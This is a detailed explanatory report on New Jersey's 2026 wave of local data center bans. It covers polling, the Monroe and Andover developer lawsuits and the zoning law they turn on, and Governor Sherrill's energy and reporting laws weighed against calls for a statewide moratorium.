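Counts by different groups are hard to compare. On the same day that Gothamist reported 93 bans, the Pinelands Alliance and ANJEC announced 109 municipal "actions". Their total included temporary halts and apparently some bans that councils had introduced but not passed. ANJEC's October figure of 122 leaves out 13 proposals but includes partial restrictions. Adding the 13 gives 135, which suggests that about three more towns a week took up the issue between early September and late October.

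ANJEC's list is useful but rough. It places Alexandria Township, which is in Hunterdon County, in Hudson County. Its only information on Hammonton is that the existing zoning does not permit data centers. It also lists six municipalities, including Newark, that have passed or proposed moratoriums, although state law rarely lets towns suspend development applications. Mercer and Warren counties have passed one-year moratoriums, but New Jersey counties do not control zoning, so these probably have limited force.

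The total is also a poor measure of how many projects the bans have stopped. Of the 12 municipalities in the first table, only New Brunswick, Monroe, Andover and Bayonne clearly faced a developer with a particular site in mind.

### What voters told pollsters

Two universities polled New Jersey voters in the spring, before most of the bans. Fairleigh Dickinson University surveyed 805 registered voters from March 20 to 28, with a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points after weighting. It found that 65 percent supported a ban on new data centers "until more power plants can be built" and 32 percent opposed it, according to Insider NJ's *FDU Poll*. Support was 69 percent among Democrats and 61 percent among Republicans.

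Before asking what the state should do, interviewers told people that New Jersey generates less electricity than it uses, that data centers are adding demand, and that the combination has raised bills. They also said that data centers "are thought to be vital" to the state's economic growth. People could then choose any number of four remedies, and 76 percent chose new natural gas plants, more than chose the ban. The poll therefore measured support for a temporary halt as a way to lower bills, among people who had just been told that data centers were partly responsible for the increase. The International Union of Operating Engineers sponsored the energy questions, but the university kept control of the wording.

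Stockton University asked more directly about local bans. It interviewed 642 registered voters from April 21 to 27, also with a margin of error of 3.9 points. It found that 56 percent favored a ban in the town where they live, 22 percent opposed one and 21 percent were unsure. The parties differed more on this question, with support from 64 percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans.

But 58 percent of the same voters thought New Jersey should encourage data centers, 46 percent under strict rules and 12 percent with fewer rules. Another 35 percent wanted the state to discourage them entirely. At least 14 percent of voters must therefore have wanted a ban in their own town and also wanted the state to encourage data centers.

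Many people had no settled opinion, and only 54 percent had heard even a little about the growth of AI data centers in New Jersey. Stockton's result shows that local bans were popular in April, but not how voters felt after a summer of protests and news coverage.

### The case against bans

The main argument for accepting a data center is tax revenue. New Jersey has some of the highest property taxes in the country, and a large new building can bring in a lot of tax while adding few children to the local schools. Kenilworth's mayor, Linda Karlovitch, defended CoreWeave's project on these grounds, writing that losing Merck could have had a "devastating financial impact" on the borough's taxpayers. The argument is strongest for a town with a large empty site and weaker where the town grants a tax exemption, as Vineland did for DataOne.

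Business groups have mostly argued for more electricity. In *Poll finds voters support nearly any solution to bring down electricity costs*, the New Jersey Business & Industry Association emphasized the majorities in the Fairleigh Dickinson poll who favored new power plants, while acknowledging that voters also wanted a halt to data centers. The association has also urged the state to support AI projects that supply their own power.

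Greg Lalevee, who leads Local 825 of the operating engineers' union, took a similar position. He said data center operators need to show that they will not raise rates, and that people would be "a lot more receptive" if a data center could send surplus power to the grid. His members run heavy construction equipment, so they could gain work from data centers and power plants. But some labor groups signed a May letter asking the governor for a statewide halt.

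Several officials who passed bans would not impose one on everyone else. Pollak said data centers may suit some communities, and Moor said he would understand if some places wanted them.

Opponents reply that data centers provide few jobs for the land they use. Jersey City Mayor James Solomon said they "employ almost nobody" and that the city's industrial land should go to businesses that hire more people. DataOne's promise of about 200 permanent jobs on 107 acres, or fewer than two per acre, supports his point.

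Lower electric bills are a much weaker reason for a town ban. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Hayes that most of the effect of data centers on New Jersey's electricity prices comes from those in other states on the PJM grid. He was discussing a statewide moratorium, and a single town's ban would affect prices even less. A ban can protect neighbors from noise, generator exhaust and the loss of farmland, but a data center that moves to the next town, or to Pennsylvania, still adds to demand on the same grid.

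### How far Vineland caused the wave

New Jersey 101.5 wrote that Vineland "appeared to be a driving force" behind the bans. The link is clearest in nearby towns. Follow South Jersey's *Data Center in Monroe Twp. Shuttered Before Development Starts* (2026) reported that Monroe acted to avoid following Vineland, and also pointed to Scott Montgomery's video of the hum. In Food & Water Watch's *Monroe Township, New Jersey Bans AI Data Centers* (2026), Matt Williams of Sustain South Jersey welcomed Monroe's ban as proof that a local government can step in.

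If Vineland were the main cause, bans should be most common around it and rarer farther away. The pattern fits only partly.

| County | Municipalities with a ban or restriction | Share of the county's municipalities |
|---|---|---|
| Warren (northwest) | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Gloucester (next to Vineland) | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Burlington (south-central) | 14 of 40 | 35% |
| Cumberland (includes Vineland) | 4 of 14 | 29% |
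| Bergen (northeast) | 4 of 70 | 6% |

The Warren figure comes from County Commissioner James Kern, who said in September that 14 towns had adopted an ordinance since the county sent out its model and that three others already had similar protections. The other figures come from ANJEC's October list, which does not include Vineland.

Gloucester County and the low share in Bergen County fit the theory well. Warren County does not, because it has the highest share but lies at the other end of the state. Kern's reasons were also local. He said in WRNJ Radio's *Warren County commissioner shares model ordinance on data center siting* that many Warren County residents rely on private wells and that the surrounding Highlands region supplies drinking water to most of New Jersey. His model was circulating before Montgomery's video spread in March.

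Other towns had their own reasons. Pemberton residents were tired of warehouses, while New Brunswick and Bayonne were fighting local projects. A 2020 update to Jersey City's master plan had already recommended that the city stop permitting data centers in industrial zones. Around Kenilworth, a residents' group alerted neighboring towns and won bans there, FRANKBRILLJR reported. High electric bills gave people throughout the state a reason to take notice.

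The unpermitted generators in Vineland became public too late to explain much of the spread of bans. Floodlight and the Guardian published their investigation on August 27, six days before Gothamist reported 93 bans. Any earlier effect Vineland had on other towns came mainly from the noise, the size of the project and anger over how the city had approved it.

Towns copying one another probably did as much to spread the bans as any single project. Dziobek described a "feedback loop" in which one town passes a ban and a neighbor will "grab the exact ordinance and pass it". CRAN sped this up by training residents and working with officials. During the summer, it told The New Jersey Democrat that it had worked in most of the first 20 towns and was active in 40 more (*DATA CENTERS UNDER FIRE*). Campaigners could point to the Vineland data center, which people could hear for themselves, but many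 towns, especially in the north, would probably have acted without it.

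## June to December 2026: developers challenge the bans in court

Two developers have sued New Jersey townships over data center bans. Hexa Builders, based in Princeton, sued Monroe Township in Gloucester County on June 5, 2026. National Land Developers, a Pennsylvania company, sued Andover Township in Sussex County on July 10. Both townships had changed their zoning to allow a data center before they banned data centers. Hayes counted only these two lawsuits in early August. As of December 5, the press does not appear to have reported a third lawsuit, a settlement, or a ruling on whether either ban is valid.

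### How Monroe changed its rules

Hexa bought about 170 acres of farmland on Black Horse Pike for $5 million in 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). The township's redevelopment plan for the site allowed warehouses, and in 2025 the council added data centers. *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit* (McKillop, 2026) dates that change to March, while Pinelands Alliance (2026) gives June 25. March is more likely, because the township numbered the ordinance as its second of the year.

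In January 2026 the planning board gave preliminary approval to two warehouses of about 522,000 and 1.1 million square feet. Hexa then asked to turn the larger one into a data center, which news reports usually describe as 1 million square feet. The lawsuit depends heavily on the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened in Monroe |
|---|---|
| January 8 | Planning board approves the two warehouses |
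| January 28 | Council asks the board to draft standards for data centers |
| March 11 | Council pulls the draft standards from its agenda |
| March 25 | Council introduces the repeal of data centers as a permitted use on Hexa's land |
| April 8 | Council introduces the townwide ban; Hexa applies for a data center |
| April 22 | Council adopts both ordinances |
| May 12 | Planning board finds Hexa's application incomplete |
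| May 13 | Both ordinances take effect |
| June 5 | Hexa sues |

Monroe Township's *Draft Ordinance* (2026) set strict standards that the township later abandoned. It called for a 500-foot rear setback, closed-loop cooling, a nighttime limit of 50 dBA at the property line of any neighboring home, and yearly sound tests for five years. Hexa says it was "ready, willing and able" to meet these standards. The draft could help the company in court because it suggests that the township once thought rules would be enough without a ban.

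But the draft would also have prohibited any data center that relied on the public grid until the state or federal government regulated the source of its power. Until then, Hexa could have built only a data center that made its own electricity, like the one in Vineland. The draft called this restriction a moratorium, which New Jersey towns can rarely impose, so the draft also had legal problems.

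Hexa's complaint also quotes Mayor Gregory Wolfe as saying on March 25 that the township would "deny any applications for that use", according to Janoski (2026), in *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds*. The planning board had not yet received the data center application, so the company can argue that the township had prejudged it. Follow South Jersey reported that Wolfe also said at the meeting that he wanted to avoid a rushed and unlawful ordinance that the township would have to defend in court.

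### Two unusual clauses in Monroe's ban

Monroe Township added two clauses to its ban that go further than most towns' bans. One says that an earlier approval or redevelopment agreement gives no right to a data center unless the data center was already operating lawfully when the ban took effect. The other makes it a violation to "apply for" a permit or approval for a data center or anything substantially similar. The township can seek fines for each day a violation continues after a notice and up to ten days to comply.

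The clause on earlier approvals conflicts with state law if a developer has approval for a data center. Under section 40:55D-49 of the Municipal Land Use Law, preliminary site plan approval generally protects a project from zoning changes for three years, except changes that concern public health and safety. A town cannot cancel that protection by ordinance. But Hexa gains little from this because the planning board approved warehouses.

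The clause on applying is harder to defend. State law lets an owner seek a variance from a ban, and a town can hardly punish the owner for asking. The clause probably did not cover Hexa's April 8 application, which came before the ban took effect, but it could still discourage later developers. If a judge struck out either clause, the rest of the ban would probably survive, because the ordinance has a severability clause.

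### Hexa's claims

The complaint has 20 counts, and McKillop reports that each seeks more than $300 million. Some are ordinary zoning claims that the ban is arbitrary, the township exceeded its powers and it failed to give proper notice. Others rely on the federal and state constitutions. Hexa also invokes the "square corners" doctrine, a New Jersey principle that public bodies must deal fairly with people and not exploit technicalities against them.

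Hexa's most novel claim is that banning data centers burdens everyone's speech, because they carry email, text messages and social media. Monroe's attorney, Todd Gelfand, replied that the ordinance regulates a building and not what anyone says. Ronald Chen, a constitutional law professor at Rutgers, agreed with the township on this point. He told Janoski that if courts accepted Hexa's argument, the First Amendment would protect practically every utility and "make local government impossible".

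Hexa's attorney, Jim Maley, says the $300 million is the lost value of the project. That is 60 times what Hexa paid for the land, and the company had no tenant for the site in April, according to Follow South Jersey. Even if Hexa overturns the ban, it may not receive any money, because the usual remedy in a New Jersey zoning case is to invalidate the ordinance or send an application back to the board.

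To win damages on its federal due process claim, Hexa would have to show that the township's conduct "shocks the conscience". The federal appeals court that covers New Jersey adopted that test for land use disputes in *United Artists Theatre Circuit v. Township of Warrington* (2003). Giving in to angry residents is unlikely to meet that test. Evidence of corruption or personal hostility would help Hexa more.

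### The move to federal court

Monroe moved the case to the federal court in Camden on July 6, arguing that some of the claims concerned the US Constitution. On July 28 Gelfand wrote to Judge Edward Kiel seeking dismissal. In response, Maley asked the judge on August 3 to return most of the state-law claims to New Jersey Superior Court, and on August 4 to reject the township's request, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026).

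The zoning dispute may return to state court however the judge rules on these requests. Monroe has said it will ask him not to keep the state claims if he dismisses the federal ones. Maley argues that state judges know land use law better and should first decide whether the township broke it. He acknowledged that Hexa's constitutional claims would be weaker if the township did not break that law.

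Maley is also one of three commissioners who govern Collingswood, a Camden County borough that banned data centers on August 3. Two residents asked whether he would recuse himself. The borough's solicitor found no legal conflict, but Maley abstained and called the measure "a ban of reaction". He also said Collingswood had no room for a data center.

### National Land Developers v. Andover Township

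Andover spent years preparing the site that National Land Developers wanted. The township declared an 812-acre area in need of redevelopment in 2021, according to Insider NJ's *AI Data Center Sparks Sussex Collision*. It added data centers to the permitted uses in September 2025 and raised their height limit to 65 feet in April 2026, according to WRNJ Radio's *Developer files lawsuit challenging Andover Township data center ordinance* (2026).

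On May 7 Andover's council, the township committee, introduced further standards for data centers. This was the heated meeting at which police removed a speaker. On May 12 the committee introduced a townwide ban, which it adopted unanimously on May 28.

Andover Township gave up potential revenue. Mayor Tom Walsh said a data center could have paid $5 million a year for 30 years in place of property taxes (Township Journal, 2026). The land now brings in about $29,000 a year, which the township shares with the county and school district (Township Journal, *Andover Township moves to ban data centers after heated public backlash*).

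National Land Developers wants the court to invalidate the ban and award attorney's fees. Its complaint is more about how the township acted than about constitutional rights. The company says Andover did not give the required notice, had no valid planning reason for the ban and did not change its master plan first. It also says the Land Use Board, Andover's planning board, never sent the committee a required report.

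Andover adopted the ban 16 days after introducing it. The township's attorney, Fred Semrau, had noted that a review by the board usually takes 30 to 45 days, according to Township Journal's *Developer sues Andover over data center ban* (2026). The short interval does not by itself invalidate the ban, because the law gives the board a maximum of 35 days and no minimum. But a council can act without the board's report only after the 35 days have passed, so Andover acted too soon if the board in fact sent no report.

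The township said it had "no interest in settling", WRNJ Radio reported. It later asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Insider NJ's *A Rocky Date with Data in Andover*. The township argued that nobody had formally served it with the complaint, and that the company does not own the land and had lost its agreement to buy it before suing. The landowner's attorney wrote that the owner has nothing to do with the suit and plans to build warehouses that the township has already approved.

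The argument about ownership is the stronger of the two, since a company can usually correct a failure to serve a complaint. New Jersey allows people to challenge zoning if it affects their right to "use, acquire, or enjoy" property, so a company with a contract to buy land would normally qualify, but one whose contract has ended may not. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's suit over a data center moratorium partly because the developer had been inconsistent about its interest in the property, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*.

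The New Jersey court scheduled a hearing on Andover's motion for October 7. Its outcome does not appear to have been reported.

### How New Jersey courts judge a zoning ordinance

Courts presume that a zoning ordinance is valid, and the challenger has to prove otherwise. In *Bow & Arrow Manor v. Town of West Orange* (1973), the New Jersey Supreme Court explained that judges do not decide whether an ordinance is wise and uphold it if its merits are debatable.

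The same court set out four requirements in *Riggs v. Township of Long Beach* (1988):

1. The ordinance must advance at least one purpose of the Municipal Land Use Law, such as promoting public health or preventing conflicts between neighboring uses.
2. It must be substantially consistent with the parts of the master plan on land use and housing, unless the council follows the procedure for departing from them.
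3. It must respect constitutional limits, including due process, equal protection and the rule against taking property without compensation.
4. The town must follow the required procedures when adopting it.

The township in *Riggs* lost despite the presumption. It had tightened the zoning on a property it wanted to buy, and the court concluded that the real purpose was to lower the price.

Most data center bans should meet the first requirement, since noise, generators and large buildings are ordinary planning concerns. A town can also exclude an industry from its entire territory. In *Duffcon Concrete Products v. Borough of Cresskill* (1949), the court let a small residential borough keep out heavy industry, partly because the region had suitable land elsewhere. That reasoning weakens as more towns pass bans, but more than three-quarters of the state's municipalities had not passed one by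 late October.

Housing is the main exception to this freedom. Since the first *Mount Laurel* decision in 1975, the state constitution has required towns to make room for low- and moderate-income homes. Data centers have no such protection, as the mayor of Mantua Township, also in Gloucester County, argued in South Jersey Media's *To be clear, data centers are banned here* (2026).

The master plan requirement is also flexible. In *Manalapan Realty v. Township Committee of Manalapan* (1995), the court accepted some inconsistency as long as an ordinance did not substantially undermine the plan. Andover is more vulnerable than most towns to a challenge on this ground because it had worked to incorporate the redevelopment plan into its master plan, and its Land Use Board had already found that allowing data centers was consistent with the master plan. The committee can override the master plan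 under section 40:55D-62, but it must record its reasons.

A more practical weakness of the bans may be how towns gave notice of them. Section 40:55D-62.1 requires a town to notify affected owners individually when it changes the classification of a zoning district. In *Robert James Pacilli Homes v. Township of Woolwich* (2007), an appeals court read this to include major changes in what owners may build, even if the district keeps its name and boundaries. Towns that only published their bans in a newspaper could be vulnerable if a court treats the loss of a permitted use as that kind of change.

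Amendments to redevelopment plans do not require individual notice, so Monroe Township's separate repeal, *Ordinance O:20-2026* (2026), might keep data centers off Hexa's land even if a judge struck down the townwide ban for lack of notice.

### Which rules apply to Hexa's application

Hexa's best argument is probably about timing. Towns could once change their zoning while an application was pending, even in response to it, and the *Manalapan* court upheld an ordinance that kept out a Home Depot. The legislature ended most of that power with section 40:55D-10.5, which took effect in 2011. A board must now use the rules in force when the developer submitted the application, except for later rules about health and public safety.

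Hexa applied on April 8, two weeks before the council adopted the two ordinances, when data centers were still a permitted use on its land. The board acted one day before the ban took effect, but that timing does not matter under this rule.

But the rule protects only an application that includes the required documents. The New Jersey Supreme Court decided this in *Dunbar Homes v. Zoning Board of Adjustment of Franklin Township* (2018), a case with very similar facts. A developer had applied to build garden apartments just before a zoning change removed them from the permitted uses. The application lacked required documents, so the new zoning applied.

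Monroe says Hexa's application lacked a new Certificate of Filing from the Pinelands Commission. State rules bar a town in the Pinelands from treating an application as complete without one. Hexa acknowledges that it did not get a new certificate but says the one for the warehouses was enough. McKillop thinks seven of the 20 counts could depend on this dispute.

The township seems to have the better argument if the certificate describes a specific project, because a data center needs very different power and cooling equipment from a warehouse. If a court agrees with Hexa, the planning board will probably have to review Hexa's data center under the old rules, though the ban could still apply to everyone else.

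Hexa could also claim vested rights under older case law, which protects a developer who spends heavily in reliance on a valid permit. In *Tremarco Corp. v. Garzio* (1960), the New Jersey Supreme Court described the goal as fairness to both the owner and the public. The argument is weak for Hexa because it had no permit for a data center. It is weaker still for National Land Developers, since there is no mention in the news reports of the company filing an application.

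### Equal protection and takings

Hexa says Monroe treated its project worse than warehouses and other businesses that use a lot of water. The equal protection clause requires only a rational reason for treating them differently, unless the law singles out a protected group or restricts a fundamental right. Monroe can point to the substations, backup generators and cooling equipment that data centers need. Hexa would have a better case if the township had approved a similar data center for someone else.

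A takings claim would also be difficult. Courts consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the nature of the restriction. In *Gardner v. New Jersey Pinelands Commission* (1991), the state supreme court upheld rules that limited a farm mainly to agriculture, because the owner could still use the land productively. Hexa can still build warehouses, and it bought its land about three years before Monroe allowed data centers there. McKillop does not list a takings claim.

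Developers elsewhere have tried this approach. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes a $100 million takings claim against Hill County, Texas, over its data center moratorium. The county repealed the moratorium soon after the developer sued, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The case is little help in predicting who would win in New Jersey, because Texas counties generally lack the zoning power that New Jersey towns have. But it shows that the cost of a lawsuit can lead a local government to back down before any judge rules.

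### Which bans are strongest

Bans that towns passed before any developer arrived should be the hardest to overturn. No developer had an application pending, and it is hard to argue that the town was targeting one company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Cherry Hill also had a planner explain how data centers conflict with specific goals in its master plan, including preserving natural resources and creating jobs. That explanation gives a judge more to rely on than a general statement that residents objected.

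Manalapan Township's *Ordinance No. 2026-09* (2026) is slightly harder to defend because it removed a use the zoning already allowed. The township cited water and electricity use, and substantial development in the areas where data centers had been permitted. Changed surroundings are a conventional reason to rezone, so the ordinance should be fairly safe in court unless an owner had already applied to build a data center.

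Andover and Monroe are more vulnerable because they encouraged data centers, started writing standards for them and then banned them within weeks. McKillop, whose firm advises both developers and municipalities, says both lawsuits target that sequence. Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze* reported that a judge was skeptical of Imperial County's reasons for freezing data center approvals after the county reversed its approval of a nearly 1-million-square-foot project. Monroe, however, had approved only warehouses, not a data center.

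A town may change its mind, and residents' objections can be a good reason if they concern noise, traffic or other planning matters. Matthew Hale, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, told Hayes that the bans are on firm legal ground because state law gives municipalities so much control. He is probably right about most of them. In Andover the main risk is that the committee skipped a required step, which it could correct by adopting the ban again. Monroe cannot solve its problem by readopting its ban, because a new ordinance would not change the date of Hexa's application.

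Most of the state's bans are also past the ordinary deadline for a court challenge, although a judge can extend it in the interest of justice. The deadline is generally 45 days, the same as for challenging a planning board's approval. Hexa sued 44 days after Monroe adopted its ban, and National Land Developers sued 43 days after Andover adopted its own. A developer who misses the deadline can still seek a variance or argue that the ban is unreasonable for a particular property.

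## May to December 2026: the state chooses rules over a moratorium

On May 14, 2026, more than 60 environmental, labor and community groups asked Governor Mikie Sherrill to halt new data centers in New Jersey. On May 27 she announced a plan to regulate them instead. Under the plan, her office says, data centers should pay for their own energy, report their energy and water use, invest in the towns around them and provide good union jobs.

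Sherrill said on August 27 that she had delivered all four. Two are laws, and the other two are optional guidance for towns. She signed a third law that day, which canceled $250 million in tax credits. Lawmakers had started on the two main laws before she announced the plan. They filed the energy bill before she took office in January, and Senator Teresa Ruiz introduced the reporting bill, *Senate, No. 3379* (2026), on February 9.

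### Who pays for the grid

Sherrill signed the energy law on July 7. New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026), as the Senate amended it on June 18, creates a separate class of electricity rates for large data centers in three steps:

1. The Board of Public Utilities has 12 months to set standards and decide which data centers count as large. The cutoff can't be higher than 50 MW. The board must add together data centers that share an owner or a site, so a company can't escape the rules by dividing a project.
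2. Each electric utility then has 180 days to propose its new rates.
3. The utility starts charging them once the board approves.

If the board and the utilities use all the time they have, the proposals will arrive in January 2028. The law has therefore not yet changed what any data center pays.

The new rates must cover the cost of any power lines, substations and other equipment that a utility builds mainly for a large data center. The customer must guarantee payment for at least 85 percent of the electricity supply it requests, normally for ten years. A company that asked for 100 MW and used only 40 MW would still pay for 85 MW. The customer must also post a deposit or other security, pay for the utility's engineering studies and disclose any similar request it has made to another utility. These terms should discourage speculative projects, which can leave households paying for equipment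 that nobody uses.

In a grid emergency, utilities must cut power to large data centers before cutting it to homes. A data center can also pay other customers to use less electricity when demand is highest, for example by installing batteries, and count the reduction toward its own obligations.

The bill tells the board only to "incentivize" new clean generation or storage and to give companies that commit to it priority for a grid connection. The governor's office overstated this provision in August when it said the law "requires data centers to bring their own clean energy". The bill doesn't define "clean", so the board may have to decide whether gas fuel cells like DataOne's qualify. New Jersey LCV (2026) praised the legislation but called on the state to mandate clean energy next.

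The law also leaves wholesale power prices to federal regulators. New Jersey can decide how its customers divide the cost of serving a data center in Kenilworth, but it can't make a data center in Virginia pay for raising the price of capacity across PJM.

### Reports every six months

The reporting law covers nearly every data center in the state, whatever its size. The main exception is for facilities that hospitals and other health care providers use for their own operations. Owners must report to the Board of Public Utilities twice a year for three years, after which the board decides whether to make the requirement permanent. McKillop and McGowan (2026), in *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, list what each report must contain:

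- total electricity use, with separate figures for cooling and for the computers
- total water use, the highest daily use and the source of the water
- agreements with electric utilities and public water systems
- on-site and backup power supplies, with information about their permits

Much of this is missing from the public record in Vineland, including peak-day water use and the agreements with the two electric utilities. Owners must also give the board 60 days' notice before any substantial change that would affect a report. DataOne's switch from gas engines to fuel cells would probably have required this notice.

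Accounts differ on how much the public will see. The lawyers McKillop and McGowan write that the board must publish each report within 30 days. Nieto-Munoz (2026) writes in *Data centers must report water, energy use under new law* that the state would release a summary and that the law limits what people can get through public records requests. The lawyers' more detailed account may explain the difference. They describe one confidential category, the efficiency measurements that data centers with state financial incentives must submit. The state can publish those only as anonymous totals for at least five facilities.

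In *Sherrill acts on data centers. Critics want more* (Knapp, 2026), Ben Dziobek of CRAN objected that companies will submit their own figures without an independent audit and that the law does not limit their water or power use. The first objection matters in Vineland, where DataOne maintained that its 62 gas generators needed no permits. What appears in a self-reported list depends on what the company thinks belongs there. But regulators and neighbors could at least check a false or incomplete report against satellite images and utility records.

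### Community benefits, labor and tax credits

On August 25 the state sent municipalities guidance on negotiating community benefits agreements, which can cover topics such as noise, lighting, emergency services and money for schools. Three state agencies offered technical help. "We know these companies drive a hard bargain," Sherrill said at the signing. The guidance does not require developers to sign an agreement. A town has the most leverage before it approves a project or grants a tax break, so the advice helps a town much less if it has already done both.

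The labor part of the plan is also guidance. According to NJEDA's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers*, this part explains state labor standards, including prevailing wages (minimum pay rates for construction workers on certain projects) and project labor agreements (terms set with unions before work begins). Neither NJEDA nor the governor's office describes a new labor law for data centers.

The tax credit law changed considerably in the legislature. Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy and others introduced the *End Data Center Tax Credits Act* (2026) on June 1. It would originally have moved $250 million in AI data center tax credits to energy storage and a temporary tax credit for some households. NJ State House News Service reported that the household credit would have been a single $100 payment and that lawmakers later decided to cancel the $250 million entirely. The Assembly passed the bill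 74 to 4 on June 30, according to *Legislature votes to eliminate $250 million in AI data center tax credits* (Seewald, 2026).

The New Jersey Business & Industry Association and an electrical workers' union, IBEW Local 102, had urged lawmakers to keep the credits. In joint testimony, they argued that neighboring states were competing hard for AI projects and that New Jersey was ending the program before it had time to work.

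### What applies in Vineland and Kenilworth

Both data centers were under construction before Sherrill announced her plan, and the new measures reach them unevenly.

| Measure | Vineland | Kenilworth |
|---|---|---|
| Energy law | Probably not for power from the city's utility; yes for power from Atlantic City Electric | Yes, with exemptions for service PSE&G approved before July 7 |
| Reporting law | First report due by late February 2027 | Covered, but has little to report before it opens |
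| Benefits guidance | Voluntary, and the city has already approved the plan | Voluntary, but the council is still considering a tax deal |
| Labor guidance | Unclear which standards apply | State aid probably brings prevailing wages |
| Tax credit repeal | No known effect | Leaves CoreWeave's $250 million in place |

The energy law applies to customers of an "electric public utility". New Jersey generally does not treat a city's own utility as a public utility when it serves customers inside the city, so electricity from Vineland's municipal utility probably falls outside the law. Atlantic City Electric is a state-regulated private company, so any power it sells to the site should be covered. The board must also write rules for data centers that make their own power but use the grid as a supplement or backup, as DataOne plans to do. The effect of those rules on the site will depend on which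 of the two utilities supplies most of its grid power.

Kenilworth buys its power from PSE&G, which the law clearly covers. Until June 18, the bill would have applied the new rates only to a customer's new data centers. The Senate removed that limit but added a partial exemption for service a utility had approved before the law took effect. For that service, CoreWeave does not have to give the 85 percent guarantee, post a deposit or pay for studies. It still has to follow the rules on reducing demand and pay its share of certain PJM costs, though the board can phase in those payments.

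Any power above the approved amount gets no exemption. If PSE&G had approved only the roughly 56 MW that a 40 MW computing system needs, expanding to 250 MW would put about 194 MW under the full rules. If it had approved all 250 MW, the full rules would apply to none of the project. PSE&G does not appear to have published the amount it approved.

The reporting law treats the two sites differently because of their ages. Nebius first delivered computing capacity in Vineland in November 2025, less than a year before the law took effect, so it has six months to file instead of three. Sierra Club's *Governor Sherrill Signs Energy & Water Reporting Bill* (2026) adds that proposed data centers must report too, although a building that isn't running has no normal use to measure. CoreWeave will also have to submit efficiency figures because it has a state tax credit. But it is the only company with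 a credit from the AI program, so the state may not have the five subsidized facilities it needs to publish even an average.

Jeff Tittel, a former director of the state Sierra Club, thinks Sherrill should have taken back CoreWeave's credit. Tittel (2026) wrote in *Governor Sherrill's data center bills aren't guardrails. They're green lights* that the legislature "shut the barn door after the horse got out." The payments don't start until 2027, so the state hasn't lost the money yet. But revoking an award from a company that was meeting its terms could lead to a lawsuit and make other businesses wary of state incentives.

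### The case for a halt

The groups that wrote in May wanted Sherrill to use her emergency powers to stop approvals and construction of new data centers while the state studied their effects. Their reasons included electric bills, water, pollution and the lack of any statewide plan (Knapp 2026, *New Jersey environmental groups push for statewide moratorium on data centers*). John Reichman of EmpowerNJ, a coalition of environmental groups, said that even a 20 MW data center uses as much electricity as Montclair, a town of nearly 40,000. That is plausible, since 20 MW running constantly comes to about 175,000 MWh a year, enough for around 20,000 homes.

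Some other claims were weaker. Amy Goldsmith of Clean Water Action said that closed cooling loops "leak like a sieve" and spread PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals that researchers have linked to cancer and other diseases. A loop that leaked that badly would soon stop cooling the computers. But it is reasonable to ask which cooling fluids a data center uses, because some are PFAS under broad definitions.

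In its *Petition to the Governor of New Jersey*, the Pinelands Alliance asks for a three-year halt. The petition had nearly 7,500 signatures in mid-May and almost 9,200 in July, NJ Spotlight News reported. A5482, a bill introduced in the legislature in mid-September, would impose a six-month moratorium on data centers over 10 MW, according to Kahn's Politico article *Sherrill* (2026). The bill does not appear to have passed by early December.

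In June, Senator Troy Singleton had proposed a measure between a halt and the governor's plan. The *Responsible Data Center Development and Resource Protection Act* (2026) would set statewide rules for where large data centers can go and how they use energy and water. There is no public report that it has become law either.

Supporters of a halt are right that the state has left a gap. None of the measures Sherrill signed sets a new limit on noise, water use or air pollution, or keeps data centers away from houses and wetlands. The gap is smaller for electricity costs, because a data center that a utility approves while the board is writing its standards will have to pay the new rates once they take effect. A six-month moratorium starting in fall 2026 would have ended before the board's July 2027 deadline, so a halt meant to last until the rules are ready would have to be longer.

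### The governor's reply and her supporters

Sherrill argues that towns should decide. She told Politico that there are "other towns where it probably makes sense" to build data centers. Her spokesperson, Darwin Pham, told Hayes that she had acted "instead of doing a three-year study on the issue". She also wants AI investment in the state, and said at the August signing that New Jersey did not have to choose between innovation and accountability.

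The environmental movement is divided. Pham named the Sierra Club and New Jersey Citizen Action among the groups that back her legislative approach, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a national group, praised the July laws. Anjuli Ramos, who leads the state Sierra Club, called the reporting law "a significant step in the right direction", but the club opposes the Vineland data center. Dozens of residents and activists chanted for a moratorium on hyperscale data centers outside the South Brunswick library where Sherrill signed the bill, according to Food & Water Watch's *Concerned Residents and Advocates Confront Sherrill, Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

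Letting towns decide works best when residents hear about a project early and the town can afford to defend a ban, but neither was true everywhere. Most people in Vineland learned of the data center after the planning board had approved it, and Monroe and Andover are now in court. "We shouldn't be leaving every town to fight them alone," Dziobek said. In November, Mayor Stephen Steglik of Mount Laurel called a proposed ban "irresponsible" because developers might sue, according to Hayes (2026) in *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible.'* He and his running mate had received a combined $6,500 from Pennoni Associates, an engineering firm that works on data centers. The donations don't show that the firm influenced him, and the two lawsuits make his concern reasonable.

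### New York, Maine and electric bills

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on new data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium, which halts new large data centers for one year. Governor Sherrill could also try an executive order in New Jersey, as the May letter asked. Tittel counts at least 16 environmental moratoriums by 10 New Jersey governors over six decades, covering subjects from uranium mining to horseshoe crabs. A bill would be harder to enact while Sherrill opposes a halt, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

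Abe Silverman, the Johns Hopkins energy researcher, thinks a halt would do much less for electric bills in New Jersey than in New York. New York has its own grid, so a halt there would keep new data centers' demand off that grid. New Jersey shares PJM's grid with states that have far more data centers, such as Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

The figures for New Jersey's two best-known projects support him. If CoreWeave's campus grew to 250 MW and Vineland took 50 MW from its utilities, together they would need 300 MW, or 1 percent of the roughly 30,000 MW that PJM expects data centers to add by 2030. If a company built in Pennsylvania instead, New Jersey would also lose the tax revenue.

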